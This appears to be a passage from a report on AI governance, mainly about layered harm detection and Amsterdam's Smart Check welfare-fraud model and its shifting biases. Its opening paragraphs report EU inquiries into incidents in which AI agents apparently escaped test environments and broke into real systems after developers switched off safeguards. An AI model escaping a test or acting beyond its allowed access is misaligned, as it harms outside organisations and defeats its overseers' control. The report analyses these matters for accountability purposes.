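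*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is uncertain whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disputed its reach. The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but it defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose,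 and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition.

The Commission may have a better argument about what the companies did before the tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under the Act's preamble, developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and a developer that switches off safeguards to measure a model's hacking ability can foresee that the model might attack real systems. If the Commission wins this argument, it could examine assessments, alerts and decisions from before release. Otherwise, its powers will be weakest during testing, when these incidents happened.

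Even a successful investigation would depend on the companies' own records. The Commission can ask who at OpenAI read the 27 June alert and why the test continued, but it will get a useful answer only if somebody recorded the reason at the time.

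## Do the three layers together catch what each one misses?

Three imperfect layers can protect people well if they miss different harms. Suppose an impact assessment identifies 50% of a system's harms, monitoring detects 60% and internal audit finds 30%. These rates are invented. If each layer's successes and failures are independent of the others', the share of harms that escapes all three is the product of the miss rates:

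0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14

Only 14% escape, although even the best layer misses 40% on its own.

Suppose a fifth of all harms are invisible to every layer, perhaps because the organisation never recorded the data that would reveal them. If each layer still finds the same share of all harms, it must find a larger share of the visible ones.

| | Share of all harms found | Share of visible harms found | Share of visible harms missed |
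|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact assessment** | 50% | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5% | 37.5% |
| **Monitoring** | 60% | 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75% | 25% |
| **Internal audit** | 30% | 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5% | 62.5% |

Together, the layers miss 0.375 × 0.25 × 0.625, or 5.9%, of the visible harms, which is 4.7% of all harms. Adding the invisible fifth brings the total missed to about 25%. An organisation that measured each layer separately would see no difference between the two cases.

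Doubling the audit rate to 60% would reduce the share of harms that escape to 22%, while halving the invisible share would reduce it to 19%, even if no layer found more harms overall. Looking for harms in new places can therefore help more than searching the same places more thoroughly.

The 30% rate for internal audit is the least realistic of the three, because auditors usually find faults in the other layers rather than harms. Without audit, assessment and monitoring would miss 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of harms. Suppose the auditors find no harms directly, but their recommendations raise the assessment rate to 60% and the monitoring rate to 75%. The share that escapes then falls to 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, below the original 14%. This improvement comes only after managers have carried out the recommendations.

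### Why the layers miss the same harms

The three layers are often based on the same scope document. If the employer's assessment team leaves age off its list of groups to compare, the monthly comparison and the audit will probably leave it out too.

The way officials describe a system can also narrow every later check. In 2023, Amsterdam's court of audit disagreed with the city about whether three of the city's algorithms, including one used to look for illegal subletting, profiled people. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, quotes the court's suggestion that officials and suppliers disliked the word "profiling". EU data protection law has special rules for profiling, so a system that officials call something else may get weaker checks.

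Missing data has a similar effect. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency used simple rules to choose which students to check for misuse of grants, and these rules contributed to indirect discrimination. An agency without data on students' backgrounds cannot directly compare how its rules affect different groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests software that looks for bias without demographic data by searching for clusters of similar cases that the algorithm treats unusually. People still have to work out who is in a cluster and whether the difference in treatment is unfair.

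Staff in different layers may also share incentives and managers. If the employer rewards everyone for filling vacancies quickly, the recruiters and the compliance officer both have a reason to accept a doubtful explanation for an age gap. Schuett cites another criticism of the Three Lines Model: second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. One person may also hold two roles. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reported that the national data protection authority doubted the independence of Amsterdam's data protection officer. The officer apparently also worked as a privacy officer, and so helped shape the policy he or she had to check.

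An organisation can look for shared blind spots by writing down, for each serious harm on its list, the evidence each layer would use to find it. If two layers would use the same spreadsheet, the organisation should count them as one layer for that harm.

### How one layer can correct another

Suppose the employer's impact assessment rated age bias as unlikely, but the compliance officer compared age groups and found the six-point gap. She should reopen the assessment so the team can replace its guess about likelihood with a measured rate and look for other possible causes of bias. If early graduation dates lower scores, long career breaks might too, so the team can add career breaks to the monthly comparison.

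After the alert, the auditor can ask why the team underrated age bias. If the template gave no guidance on age, correcting the template will improve the assessment of every other system the employer buys.

Reassessment won't happen automatically. The compliance officer could close the alert as soon as the vendor adjusts the tool, leaving an assessment on file that still describes age bias as unlikely. The next team to buy a hiring tool might copy that assessment. The employer therefore needs to name someone to apply its conditions for reassessment.

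### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to build a fair system for checking welfare applications and then abandoned it. Caseworkers there read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

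In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

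The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the journalism non-profit Lighthouse Reports, identifies two weaknesses in this data. Investigators' labels depended partly on subjective judgement, and more than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

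#### Approvals and an objection

The city carried out several impact assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights. It also consulted its data protection officer, the consultancy Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, and all three approved the project. The commission is an external, independent adviser, according to *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (2025), so some of this support came from outside the city government.

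The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and others, disagreed. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. Its comments persuaded them to use fewer variables and remove age, but they kept the project. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

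#### The test and the correction

In May 2022, the city ran the model on about 11 months of past applications. Experts reinvestigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for them. The model was 30% more likely to flag people wrongly if they lacked Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This was valuable because testing the model alone could not have shown whether it would be fairer than the people it replaced.

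Whether the model seemed biased also depended on the measure, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version show.

| Measure | What it means | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statistical parity** | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **False discovery rate** | Share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| **False positive share** | Share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
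| **False positive rate** | Share of people with nothing to investigate who are flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against people without Dutch citizenship, but the false discovery rate suggests the opposite. If the true rate of problems differs between groups, no adjustment can equalise all of these measures at once. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, which was a reasonable choice but as much political as technical.

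To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for people whose applications had not deserved it. Afterwards, the model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

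The city did not try to correct other biases. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other people, and the correction widened that gap, which the city had never checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the model could still treat smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, unfairly.

#### The pilot

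The city tried the corrected model on new applications in 2023, mostly between April and August, though accounts differ on the exact months. According to Çapkurt, it scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or about 26%. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did. Staff went through a checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to a specialist.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The number of investigations also rose, although it was supposed to fall. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold for flagging people could easily have solved the rise in investigations, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

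Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 408 people were wrongly flagged, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean about 112 women and 92 men. Even an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. The pilot was therefore too small to establish whether the model was biased between men and women, but it gave the city good reason not to trust the earlier test.

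Accounts also disagree about whether the model chose cases better than caseworkers did. The city's evaluation concluded that it did, but Lighthouse Reports found almost no improvement. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly. The Pulitzer Center article instead says that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

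The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. The decision also returned applicants to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on that bias and then postponed it several times.

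#### Who found what

| Problem | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The project might be disproportionate | The Participation Council, during consultation | March 2022 |
| The first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants and men | City staff, in tests before launch | May 2022 |
| The corrected model showed the opposite bias and flagged too many people | City staff, through monitoring of the pilot | 2023 |
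| The model was biased against parents | Journalists, using data from the city | After the city released its records |

In the published accounts, internal audit made none of these discoveries. An auditor could have asked why the city had no comparison for parents, or how large the pilot needed to be. But assessment and monitoring did complement each other. Tests on past applications showed one bias, the pilot showed that the correction had not lasted, and the city stopped before it had used the model on most applicants. The project cost roughly €535,000, which is a lot for an unused model but much less than a scandal would cost.

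The city did not revise every record to reflect its findings. Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, marks the system as out of use. But after an update in September 2025, the page still contained the claim that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### A warning that nobody acted on

Amsterdam's officials were anxious to avoid a repeat of the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Over six years, the national authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt because they had to repay benefits, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

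The system included a risk model that Deloitte had developed and the benefits office used until 2020. The model learned from past data which applications to send for manual checks, and could take nationality into account. Çapkurt reports that the office, under pressure from parliament to fight fraud, introduced it quickly and without the professional safeguards needed for a careful rollout. The model disproportionately selected applications from people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000.

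Human review was a weak protection. The officials who checked these applications knew the model had rated them risky, but not why. Some later told the consultancy PwC that they might have searched the documents especially carefully to confirm the high score.

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote a memo warning that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. The memo did not address the office's risk model. Managers did not follow her advice, and she had no power to stop the harm herself. The memo became public only in 2020.

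Palmen detected a harm, but the organisation did not act when she escalated it. In Amsterdam, the pilot results reached an official, Groot Wassink, who could end the project and chose to. His decision was also much easier, because no applicants or staff depended on Smart Check yet, whereas the benefits office would have had to admit that it had mistreated people and pay them. He had political reasons too, and told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm.

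Failure to act on findings can cancel the benefit of a good detection rate. If the three layers together find 75% of harms, as in the calculation with shared blindness, but managers act on only half of those, they act on just 37.5% of all harms.

| Harms detected | Findings acted on | Harms that continue |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 90% | 32% |

In this example, making managers act helps much more than finding more harms. Many organisations seem to have given less thought to how they will make managers act. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight described internal boards that reviewed algorithms, and three of those boards had no power to decide anything. Of the others, one needed a unanimous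 vote and another a majority, while both boards in finance worked by consensus.

The boards also measured their success in different ways. One counted the problems it caught before release, and another checked that no findings were overdue for correction. A third treated a lack of public failures as success, so it could miss every harm and still count as successful as long as nobody outside noticed. The interviewees were not a representative sample, so these figures cannot show how common powerless boards are.

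### Eight harms and the layers that might find them

The ratings below cover only detection and are judgements based on the cases and calculations so far. They assume that an organisation carries out each layer competently but has only its own records.

| Harm | Impact assessment | Monitoring | Internal audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A system that should not exist**, however well it works | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only assessors normally consider whether to build it, and they may overrule objections |
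| **A sudden fault**, such as garbled CVs | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Simple counts reveal it within days, long before the next audit |
| **A gap between groups that the organisation records** | Possible | Likely | Possible | Staff can compare results directly once they have enough cases |
| **Bias against a group nobody listed**, such as parents | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Monitoring staff and auditors usually work from the assessors' list |
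| **A rare but severe error**, such as dangerous medical advice | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | People can imagine it without data, but a random sample may contain no cases |
| **Harm that continues because staff ignore alerts** | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Auditors compare alerts with what staff did about them |
| **Unpaid work by data labellers** | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | The system's results contain no trace of it, but purchasing records might |
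| **Many employers rejecting the same good applicants** | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No single employer has the records that would reveal it |

Each layer is likely to find at least one harm that the other two could easily miss, which is the best argument for having all three. But four of the eight harms have no "likely" rating for any layer, and adding staff to the same layers would not change that. The employer would need different evidence, such as interviews with labellers or results from the vendor's other customers.

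### Do internal layers give false comfort?

Critics of the Three Lines Model say that it gives organisations a false sense of security. Schuett quotes one version of the complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The recruiters may assume that the compliance officer has checked for bias, while she assumes that the vendor has, so each might be less careful than if they were solely responsible.

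Internal checks can also make outsiders less suspicious, or leave them out until the important decisions have been made. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin and years after work had started. She felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide. She later praised staff for their many protocols, but worried these had obscured political questions, such as when it is acceptable to profile people at all. De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended tool and still continued with a bad idea.

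The objection is strongest when an organisation treats a completed check as a reason to proceed. Amsterdam officials had collected approvals showing that the project met various requirements, but the people most likely to suffer from it had already rejected it. In such a case, three layers of paperwork could make a doubtful project harder to stop than no paperwork would, because opponents would have to argue against all of it.

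However, outsiders depend on the records that these layers create. Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. Similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. The city could not legally share individual applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. These included results for parents, a group the city had not checked for bias.

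Outsiders have much less evidence to work with when an organisation has done no tests. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said that it had never audited its model for bias. In the childcare benefits affair, the missing evidence concerned consequences. PwC found 41 preliminary fraud inquiries that had used the risk scores of more than 9,000 people, but could not establish whether anyone had lost benefits as a result.

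The records are also limited because the journalists had to trust the city to run their tests honestly. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The internal checks also may not be the reason for Amsterdam's openness, since a city that wants to be open may be more willing both to carry out checks and to answer journalists.

Some laws require both internal and outside scrutiny. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines two of them, the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. Both require online platforms to assess their own risks. The EU law also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits and allows approved researchers to request data about systemic risks.

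Terzis and colleagues warn that the outside checks may weaken if traditional audit firms dominate them, because these firms tend to favour standard procedures and may divide the work among subcontractors working to tight deadlines. An outside auditor who starts from the company's own list of risks could also miss the same harms as its staff. In Amsterdam, the journalists found the bias against parents because they could request a comparison that was not on the city's list.
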